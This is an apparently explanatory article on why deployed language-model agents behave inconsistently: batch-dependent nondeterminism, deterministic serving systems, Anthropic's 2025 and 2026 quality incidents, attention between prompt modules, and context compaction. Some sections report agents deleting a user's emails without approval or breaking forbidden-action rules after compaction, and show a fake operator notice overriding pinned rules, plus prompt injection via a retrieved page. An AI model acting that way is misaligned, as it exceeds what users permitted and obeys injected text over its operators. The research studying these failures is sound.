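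A server that received the same set of requests again would therefore produce exactly the same replies. But each user controls only one of those requests, and the number of others depends on how busy the server is. No text passes between users, but their requests are processed in the same batch, and the size of that batch is shared state that does not appear in any interface.

### From a rounding error to a different agent run

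A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, because the most likely token is well ahead of the others. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example by Joshi and colleagues, a model completing the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" assigns a probability of 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter". A tiny change in the scores can reverse their order. Each later word depends on the words before it, so the rest of the text may change too.

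Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly two replies to the same request diverge. They ran 350 requests one at a time through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and recorded 512 tokens of each reply, then sent the same requests at six per second so that the server batched them. The two replies typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. After the first difference, though, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

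Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero to an ordinary server running vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports 80 different replies. According to the blog post *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

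Those two phrases may mean the same thing to a reader, but an agent can also be nearly tied between two actions, such as approving a refund claim and asking for a photograph. The number of other people using the server at that moment may then determine which it does. If it asks, the customer answers, the harness adds the answer to the record, and every later call has a different input than it would have had if the agent had approved the claim.

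How much this changes the quality of results is less clear. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Berk Atıl and others, which found that the best and worst task outcomes available across repeated runs of hosted models differed by up to 70%. That figure is an extreme. Joshi and colleagues, who cite the same research, note that final answers often vary much less than the wording around them, as with the chosen option in a multiple-choice test.

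### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

Thinking Machines Lab proposed to remove the dependence by rewriting the kernels. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever the size of the batch and wherever in the batch it sits. Let $F_n$ be the kernel applied to a batch $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and let $X'$ be another batch, of size $m$. Then Zhao and colleagues define batch invariance as

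$$x_i = x'_j \implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j \quad \text{for all } n, m, i, j.$$

Only three kinds of operation need rewriting: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which each token draws on earlier ones). These add up many numbers, whereas the model's other operations process each number separately.

In the example with two cores, a batch-invariant kernel must either always split a row between the cores or never split it, so it can't use the fastest method for every batch size. If it never splits, one core is idle whenever the batch contains a single row. If it always splits, it performs an unnecessary step whenever the batch is large.

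vLLM and another open-source serving program, SGLang, both adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer than its normal mode on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's own version, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Later papers report larger losses. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests and 931 for eleven. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic reply, the rate fell 56%, to about 415, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with vLLM's batch-invariant mode on much larger models, and traced most of the delay to matrix multiplication and attention.

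The 56% and 74% figures are close to worst cases. When Gond and colleagues ran thousands of requests in SGLang's deterministic mode, throughput fell by 24% to 36%. This is consistent with the LMSYS result, since a job that takes 34% longer has about 26% lower throughput. A provider would still need a strong reason to accept that loss on all its traffic.

### Checking afterwards, or keeping the batch size constant

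LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, lets the server generate text with the usual fast kernels and checks it afterwards. After every few dozen tokens, the server runs the same model over them again in a batch of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same every time. If the second run produces the same tokens, the server sends them to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the second run, discards the rest and resumes from there. The server also replaces the fast run's cache entries with those from the second run, because the old entries could still contain rounding differences that would affect later tokens.

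The check is fast because the server can process all the tokens in the window in parallel, as it does with a prompt. The server runs it only for requests that require deterministic replies. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, within 3% of the fully non-deterministic rate. The shop could therefore request deterministic replies when money is at stake and skip the check for questions about opening hours.

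CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, prevents the differences. It relies on most ordinary kernels being position-invariant, which means a request gets the same result anywhere in the batch if the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then pads every decode batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, such as 256. It also ties each sequence of random draws to a request instead of a place in the batch. For the few kernels that are not position-invariant, it replaces or restricts the method. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

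The dummy entries waste computation when few requests are active. With a single active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once its fixed batch size exceeded 64. Handling prompts one at a time also creates queues. In a test that began with 256 requests arriving together, CoRun did no decoding for the first 30 seconds. It suits large offline jobs, such as evaluating a model, better than services where customers are waiting for a reply.

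The two papers report different results for LLM-42's performance when every request needs a deterministic reply. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. The difference may come from the models. Gond and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model and had to recompute at most 11% of tokens in their offline tests. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the check rejected 18% of tokens on a different model of similar size and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They suggest that in such a model a rounding difference can change which parts process a token, so the results differ by much more than the original rounding difference.

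Zhao and colleagues state CoRun's guarantee as a contract. Let $Y$ be the reply to a prompt $x$ with seed $s$, when the other requests are $\mathcal{C}$, the request's position in the batch is $p$ and the order of arrival is $a$. Then

$$Y(x, s; \mathcal{C}, p, a) = Y(x, s; \mathcal{C}', p', a')$$

for any other valid $\mathcal{C}'$, $p'$ and $a'$. The contract assumes the same weights, sampling settings, hardware and software, and the same division of the model among chips. Their test of it used 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens of output, which seems very short when replies often diverge only after hundreds of tokens. But it also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, and that can reveal a rounding difference long before the text changes.

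### Determinism across kernels, scheduler and cache

Batch size is only one of the things that vary inside a server. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, argue that a guarantee of determinism has to cover the server as a whole, and they define it by what comes out. Take two runs $T_1$ and $T_2$ of a server with the same configuration, containing requests $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same prompt and the same initial state of the sampler. Write $\mathrm{view}_r(T)$ for the sequence of scores and tokens that request $r$ receives in run $T$. The server is deterministic if one of the two sequences is always the beginning of the other:

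$$\mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1).$$

One run may stop earlier than the other, but their scores must be bitwise identical up to the end of the shorter sequence. The definition does not include batches, chunks or caches, so the result must not depend on them.

Qin and colleagues then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two sets of attention kernels. They varied the batch, how the scheduler split the prompt, whether the server processed a token in prefill or in decode, and whether it reused cached results. With the model Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations gave matching scores throughout. The fourth, in SGLang, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode, because its kernels for the two stages use different numerical methods. With Gemma3-4B,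 all four configurations produced mismatches under every kind of variation. In both vLLM configurations, none of the 90 comparisons between different ways of splitting the prompt matched.

A mismatch in the scores need not change a token, and Qin and colleagues do not call these results bugs. But the results show how much a guarantee can depend on the conditions of its test. The guarantee for SGLang's deterministic mode depended on an unstated assumption about the model. LMSYS had tested the mode on Qwen3-8B, using prompts that shared their openings and batches of varying composition, and every test had produced only one distinct output.

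Whether prefill and decode give the same results matters especially for agents, because each turn sends the whole history back to the model. The server first computed the results for the agent's own earlier words in decode. If those results are still in the cache, the next turn can reuse them. If the server has deleted them to free memory, it recomputes them in prefill, and they may differ slightly. The agent's next action could then depend on how much memory other users needed while the customer was typing.

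Vosti, the server that Qin and colleagues built, chooses its kernels once for a given model and hardware and keeps them as the load varies. It reuses a cached result only after checking that the preceding tokens match exactly. Their proof has two parts. The first shows that the scheduler and cache always supply the right inputs, assuming that each kernel gives a request the same result it would get alone. The second shows that the kernels meet this assumption. Both parts are necessary because a kernel that meets it still gives a wrong result if the cache supplies entries from another prompt.

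The proof for the engine is almost 65,000 lines long, for about 14,000 lines of code, and it assumes that the compiler and the chip are correct. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It decoded faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but, in a simulated agent workload, was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' normal modes. Qin and colleagues also point out that determinism doesn't imply correctness, since a server that gave every token a score of zero would satisfy their definition.

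### Which differences need control

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, think that identical output is the wrong goal. They ask which differences affect later steps. Let $\pi$ pick out the properties of a result that the rest of the process uses. Two results $y$ and $y'$ are then process-equivalent if

$$\pi(y) = \pi(y').$$

For a coding agent, $\pi$ might cover the tested behaviour of a change, its new dependencies and the files it touches. For the refund agent, it might cover the order number, the decision and the amount, so two results that differ only in the wording of the apology would count as the same. The agent's behaviour may vary freely inside a bounded region that Mandl and colleagues call a Deterministic Envelope. At the end of this region, a fixed check determines whether the result becomes the new official state. They add that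 an irreversible action may need a check before it happens.

This is much less demanding than deterministic serving, and it covers variation from every source, including deliberate randomness. But two acceptable results may still differ in ways that matter. If one run refunds $40 for the vase and another refunds $90, both pass a check for the $100 limit. Mandl and colleagues treat this as a robustness problem, to address with tighter rules, comparison of several runs or human review. Choosing $\pi$ is also difficult for an agent that reads its own history, because the wording of an apology can influence what the model does two turns later. Mandl and colleagues can accept this if those turns come before the check, but a process that continues past the check with the same history keeps the difference.

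Joshi and colleagues object to determinism itself because a model defines a probability distribution over replies, and returning a single fixed reply per prompt hides the rest of that distribution. They report that some dangerous replies appear only when a tester samples the same model many times. They would rather have servers keep the distribution of replies stable (distributional reproducibility), or at least the meaning of the replies (semantic stability).

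Most of this argument is against testing at temperature zero with one sample, which deterministic serving does not require. According to LMSYS, SGLang accepts a seed with each request. The same prompt and seed give the same reply even at temperatures above zero, and a new seed gives a new sample. A tester can therefore collect many different replies and still reproduce any that went wrong.

The shop needs only a good record of the run to find out what happened in a disputed refund, but determinism helps an engineer find out why. Suppose she removes one sentence from the prompt, runs the case again and sees the agent refuse the refund. On an ordinary server, either the edit or the batch size could have caused the change, and she would need many runs of both versions to tell which. On a deterministic server with the same seed, one run of each version shows that the edit changed the outcome,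 although she would need more cases to show that the edit matters in general.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

The variation described so far comes from servers working as intended. But in August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving layer made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic attributes the decline entirely to these bugs and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

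The first fault was in routing. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The engineers who changed the load balancing seem to have assumed that any server offering Sonnet 4 would serve a short request equally well, which had been true until that month.

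The errors also clustered because routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too, so a harness that retried within the same conversation would often have reached the same server again. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached the last platform, Amazon Bedrock, on 18 September.

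The second fault corrupted output. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users got Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

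The third went back to at least December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero and added a workaround. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations could then differ on which token was the most probable, and the server could drop that token.

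In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the servers used approximate top-k, an operation that is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. The compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on.

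Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems. Engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but Anthropic reversed the change for that model too as a precaution. It then switched to an exact version of the operation, which had once been ruled out as too slow but whose speed penalty was no longer severe.

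Anthropic's checks before release included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial deployments to small groups. They missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may not make the final answer wrong. The evaluations were also noisy. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and the model normally solves 80% of them. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and each task takes one request, it affects about four tasks and lowers the score by at most 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of the score is about 1.8 points, so nobody could distinguish that drop from chance.

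Engineers couldn't identify a cause from user reports either, because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users had no trouble at all. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because it looked routine.

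Engineers could have tested for the top-k bug more directly by running one prompt alone and in batches of different sizes, then comparing the scores. On an ordinary server, harmless rounding also makes those scores differ, so an engineer has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. With batch-invariant kernels, any difference would indicate a fault. The test would not have found the routing error, which depended on which server a request reached. To catch errors of that kind, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

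## The context window: instructions and modules that share one text

Even on a deterministic server, the model computes each reply from everything in the context window. The refund agent's window contains the refund policy written by the shop's lawyers, the marketing team's tone guide, a payment company's description of its refund tool, and the customer's complaint. The shop keeps its own prompt modules in separate files, so the marketing team can edit the tone guide without opening the refund policy. But before each call, the harness joins all these pieces into one sequence of tokens.

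### Why prompt modules are not isolated

The model's attention step works on the whole sequence. For every token $i$, the model computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, with $d$ numbers in each query and key. It scores each token $j$ by how well its key matches the query, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

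$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Token $i$ then receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$. The weights add up to 1, and their denominator includes every token up to $i$, whichever module it came from.

Suppose the model is about to decide on a refund and only three tokens matter: "limit" from the refund policy, "vase" from the complaint and "polite" from the tone guide. The marketing team then adds the word "cheerful".

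| Token | Score | Weight before the edit | Weight after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit | 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| vase | 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| polite | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| cheerful | 1 | – | 0.20 |

The original three tokens keep their scores, but each has a fifth less weight. In a real model the scores usually change too, because attention runs in many passes, each working on the output of the one before. A token draws only on earlier tokens, so new text at the end of a prompt doesn't alter the computations for the text above it. But the reply comes after all the modules, so any of them can affect it.

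The word "cheerful" may still have no effect on a refund. Training can teach a model to give irrelevant words almost no weight, and a small change in attention weights often leaves the most likely next token the same. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Instruction Bleed* that attention gives no formal basis for assuming that separate modules behave independently, though this alone does not show interference in any particular system. A heading such as "Persona" is a hint that the model has learned to interpret, but it does not block attention between sections.

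### Why data can act as an instruction

The same formula applies to text that the shop never meant as an instruction. The harness combines the lawyers' words with the customer's, so it can mark which are which. It usually does this with labels or special tokens, but these are part of the same sequence. The model computes queries, keys and values for a customer's sentence in the same way as for a sentence of policy, and it has no separate input for commands.

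Developers train models to give priority to text with certain labels. Models usually do, but because this tendency is learned, it sometimes fails. Suppose the agent searches the shop's website and retrieves an old page for staff that allows refunds of up to $500. The harness supplies the page as information, yet the model may follow it as a rule. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an outsider plants such text on purpose. Stronger protection has to come from the architecture, for example by limiting what the agent can do after it has read untrusted text.

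### Testing for interference between modules

Lin and Liu looked for interference in career-ops, an open-source agent that scores job descriptions against a candidate's background. Text files contain most of its decision rules. Let $s_i(x; \mathcal{M})$ be the score that module $i$ produces for job $x$ when the prompt contains the set of modules $\mathcal{M}$, and let $\mathcal{M}'$ be the same set after an edit to a different module. The effect of the edit is the average change in the score:

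$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[s_i(x; \mathcal{M}') - s_i(x; \mathcal{M})\right]$$

An edit's effect on the score counts as leakage if nobody intended the edit to affect the score and the 95% confidence interval for $\Delta_i$ excludes zero. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran 12 job descriptions three times with each of four prompts, the original and three altered versions, for a total of 144 trials. The score, chosen in advance, is a 1-to-5 rating of how well the candidate's CV matches the job. It averaged 2.72 with the original prompt.

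| What changed | The edit | Average shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | An unrelated 200-line module for evaluating recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.11 |
| Content | One irrelevant entry in the shared rules file | +0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Form | New heading levels, emoji markers and section order, with the same meaning | −0.08 | −0.25 to 0.08 |

Only changing the content had a detectable effect. The score rose for 8 of the 12 jobs, and the average shift was 0.63 times the standard deviation of the shifts ($d = 0.63$). None of the edits moved a recommendation from one category to another. A shift of this size would matter only for jobs close to a cut-off, or where another program ranks jobs by their exact scores.

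Lin and Liu treat the other two results as ruling out an effect of volume or form, but 12 jobs are too few to support that. The interval for form reaches −0.25, so reformatting might lower the score by more than the new entry raised it. The positive result is also open to question, because Lin and Liu chose the CV score as the agent's rating that depends most directly on the table they edited. They wrote the new entry to be irrelevant, but a maintainer could reply that a score may well respond to changes in a table it uses. An edit to the tone of the agent's emails would have been a stricter test.

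Lin and Liu present the experiment, which used one agent with one model, as an existence proof. It refutes the assumption that such interference never happens, but it doesn't establish how common or large the effect is elsewhere, or whether another model would raise or lower the score. They propose repeating the experiment on other systems, though testing every combination is infeasible for the largest of these. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has more than 10,000 user-written skill modules, which makes about 50 million pairs.

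### What happens during compaction

Modules also compete for space in the context window, which a long task eventually fills. Many harnesses start compaction well before that because models tend to be less accurate with long inputs.

The usual procedure is simple. After each turn, the harness counts the tokens in the history. If the count exceeds a threshold, it pauses the agent and asks a model, often the same one, to summarise the work so far. It then opens a fresh context containing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top), the summary and perhaps the last few turns, and the agent continues from there. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write this as a recursive update. If $\bar{z}_{t+1}$ is the old context plus the latest action and its result, $B$ is the token budget and $\mathcal{C}$ is the compactor, then

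$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar{z}_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar{z}_{t+1}| \le B \\ \mathcal{C}(\bar{z}_{t+1}; B) & \text{if } |\bar{z}_{t+1}| > B \end{cases}$$

The next compaction starts from $z_{t+1}$, so the model summarises its own summary. Once a summary omits a sentence, later summaries cannot recover it unless the harness keeps a copy elsewhere.

The compactor has to guess what the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from real runs. One agent was looking for two people who shared a name, worked in different fields, and had mothers who also shared a name. It had partly verified the name Tom, but the summary listed only the two other candidates, and the agent never returned to Tom, which was the right answer. Another agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. Its summary contained an instruction to remove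 the function everywhere, so the agent did, and the code broke. Neither agent received an error message, because every later step was consistent with the faulty summary. Omissions like the one in the first example accounted for about 90% of the failures the researchers found.

Compaction can do harm even if the agent can look everything up again. Min and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications that an agent can query as often as it likes. At each of 590 compactions, they let the agent continue from the same state with either the raw history or the summary. With the summary, its first action failed about 11 percentage points more often, and it repeated more of its earlier calls. Deleting the oldest turns worked as well as summarising them, or slightly better, until the budget became very tight. Min and colleagues suggest that a summary preserves facts but makes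 it less clear what the agent has just done and where it is in the task.

### Rules that vanish from the summary

When a harness compacts an agent's context into a summary, the summary can easily omit a standing rule, because the agent can usually carry on without it. In February 2026, Summer Yue reported that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted emails without approval afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to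 wait.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect more systematically, with nine tasks and seven models. In each task, the history contains a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does routine work, and then someone asks for exactly what the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, so no person or model has to judge whether the agent broke the rule. Each model attempted each task three times under each condition, so each cell in this table of violation rates covers 27 attempts.

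| Model | Rule never given | Rule in the full history | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen infers from the DeepSeek figures that compacting a rule can be worse than never giving it. That may be true, but a difference of 16 violations against 10 is too small to settle it.

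Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for organisational rules that a model could not infer, such as a spending limit of $100 or a required server region, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The refund limit belongs to the first group, because nothing except the prompt indicates that a $150 refund is wrong.

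The rule's location also mattered. In a test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness leaves intact. When the same rule was in a user's instruction, a memory entry or a tool result, violations rose by 33 to 50 points.

Chen also varied which model wrote the summary and which one acted on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, every agent tested broke the rule in 7% to 13% of attempts. When GLM-5.1 acted on a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the rule in 53% of attempts. Its perfect record in the table therefore depended on its own summaries, and a developer who used a cheaper model for summaries could lose that record without changing the agent's model or prompt.

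These rates come from deliberately harsh compaction. As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still contained the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A harness that allows long summaries should do better. But a long session goes through compaction many times, and violations in Chen's test reached 78% after four rounds.

### Good scores and missing rules

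A developer who looked only at task scores might not notice any of this. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested large models on three benchmarks of long tasks, which involved reproducing machine learning papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. Compaction was triggered at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, so the average number of compactions per run ranged from less than one to more than 20. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed with the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse with frequent compaction on the paper-reproduction benchmark, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

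The program benchmark has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. The models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist in their summaries, but the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

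Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. The agent's code and notes are on disk, so it can reread them after compaction, but the rules appear only in the first message. A benchmark score therefore mostly measures what the agent can recover, and the paper calls such benchmarks compaction-friendly.

They extracted 269 constraints that real users had stated before a compaction in 44 coding sessions. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It omitted 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch.

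Wang and colleagues report a much lower average, with only 17% of constraints preserved. They mostly tested smaller models and inserted each constraint at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, some of it stitched together from separate conversations. With only 10,000 tokens of context, the best compactors kept about 90% on one of their datasets. The 81% figure is probably closer to what a user of a leading coding agent would see, but it averages over all types of constraint and covers a single compaction.

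Agents do not necessarily break a rule when compaction drops it. In the program benchmark, Salle and colleagues found that after compaction, agents broke a rule that the latest summary had omitted in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule that it had kept in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the users' sessions, agents broke 7 of 24 omitted rules that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). Agents broke omitted rules more often in both settings, but both differences could be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule had already done so before any compaction.

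Santos-Grueiro (2026) found a similar gap in *Ghost in the Context*. When he replayed recorded agent runs with tighter context limits, rules stored in the ordinary history often disappeared or weakened. Yet in a separate test of behaviour, the model proposed no unsafe action in 90 attempts. He concludes that a missing rule is a fault in the system's state, but does not by itself establish unsafe behaviour.

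These results are compatible with Chen's 30%. The chance of harm is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{rule lost}) \times P(\text{occasion} \mid \text{lost}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{lost, occasion})$$

Chen always asked for the forbidden action, which set the middle factor to 1. An agent that is rebuilding a program may never have a reason to go online, so its middle factor could be near 0. Suppose the refund agent loses its limit in 30% of long conversations, 2% of those customers then ask for more than $100, and the agent agrees 40% of the time. The limit then fails in about one long conversation in 400. The shop would rarely see this failure in testing, but regularly with thousands of customers.

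### Whether long context alone weakens rules

Perhaps rules lose their force because the context grows, rather than because of the summary. The softmax formula makes this plausible. If a rule has a score of 3 and ten other tokens have a score of 0, the rule gets 67% of the weight. With 1,000 such tokens, it gets 2%, and it would need a score of about 7.6 to get back to 67%. A model could learn to produce such scores for important rules, so dilution is possible but not inevitable.

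*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested for this effect without any compaction. In a simulated debugging session, the model read eight formatting rules at the second turn. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The model later had to write a long report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time when the report came at turn 5 and 20% of the time when it came at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly all the rules at every length, so attention does not necessarily cause this decay.

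Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay and requirements persist, but the detailed results support a narrower claim. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but its compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or more. Models normally use bullet points and code blocks in technical reports, so the decay may depend on how strong that tendency is. The requirement to include the incident number also had an advantage, because each response that contained the number served as an example for the next one. Gamage acknowledges that these rules concern formatting and that whether a ban on disclosing passwords would weaken in the same way is untested.

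Another comparison suggests that dilution by length alone does not explain the violations. Gamage gave two other models 20 extra tool descriptions, about 10,000 tokens. Descriptions of realistic cloud tools increased violations, but slightly longer neutral descriptions had much less effect on one model and none on the other. In terms of the formula, the scores of the added tokens matter as well as their number.

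Chen separated the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of context length more directly, though only with GLM-5.1. The model never broke a rule that was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of attempts when it received a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, so length cannot explain the violations. But 5,900 tokens is short, and Gamage's sessions reached about 35,000. It seems that a long context makes some rules less reliable with some models, and that compaction can remove a rule altogether.

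### Pinning rules outside the summary

Chen describes constraint pinning, a way to preserve rules that compaction might delete. The harness copies each rule into a buffer that compaction does not affect, adds the exact wording back after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains it. The rules in Chen's tests took up about 47 tokens. With pinning, violations after compaction fell from 30% to 0% across all seven models.

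Chen tested whether pinning a rule also makes agents refuse too much, using permitted requests such as a purchase below the limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of these requests, compared with 90% for agents with the rule in their ordinary history.

To identify the rules, Wang and colleagues used a small language model that reads only the user's messages and adds any constraint it finds to a list, which the harness attaches to each summary. The list contained more than 90% of the constraints. The researchers tested compliance by asking the agent to choose between two actions, so guessing would score 50%. The agent chose the compliant action about 54% of the time with the ordinary summary alone and 93% to 96% of the time when the list was attached. Chen points out that pinning works only for rules that the harness can extract as a quotation. A user who complains three times about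 long emails, for example, has expressed a preference but hasn't given the harness a sentence to copy.

The pinned rules also need enough space. Santos-Grueiro recommends that the harness reserve part of the context for them, check before each call that the complete set fits, and stop if it doesn't. Otherwise the harness might shorten the rules to make room, and the problem would return.

Pinning keeps text in the context window but does not change how the model treats it. When Chen placed a fake operator notice in the recent history that claimed to replace the pinned rules, agents broke the rules in 17% of attempts. A label stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced this to 10%. The label, the notice and the rules were all tokens in the same sequence, so the model had no certain way to identify which came from the operator. In the inbox experiment, where nobody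 tried to deceive the agent, it still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user repeated the instruction.

A pinned rule is therefore still a prompt-only constraint, though the model is more likely to read it. The shop should pin instructions that no code can check, such as asking for a photograph when a story seems doubtful. A check in the harness or the payment service enforces the $100 limit whatever the summary contains.

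### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model. These changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The model weights were not the cause, and Anthropic confirmed that its API and serving layer were unaffected.

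On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. The change passed internal evaluations, in which medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks with much less delay. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change. The evaluations had detected the loss of quality but could not determine whether users would accept it in return for speed.

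On 26 March, Anthropic released a change intended to make resuming old sessions cheaper. Claude's reasoning from earlier turns normally stays in the history, so the model can read why it made each edit. The server deletes its cache of that history after a period of inactivity. If a user returned after more than an hour, the server would have to process the whole history again, so the harness was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and send a shorter request.

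Because of a bug, it also deleted the old reasoning on every later turn, so each request kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, it deleted even the current turn's reasoning. Claude had less and less record of why it had done anything, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

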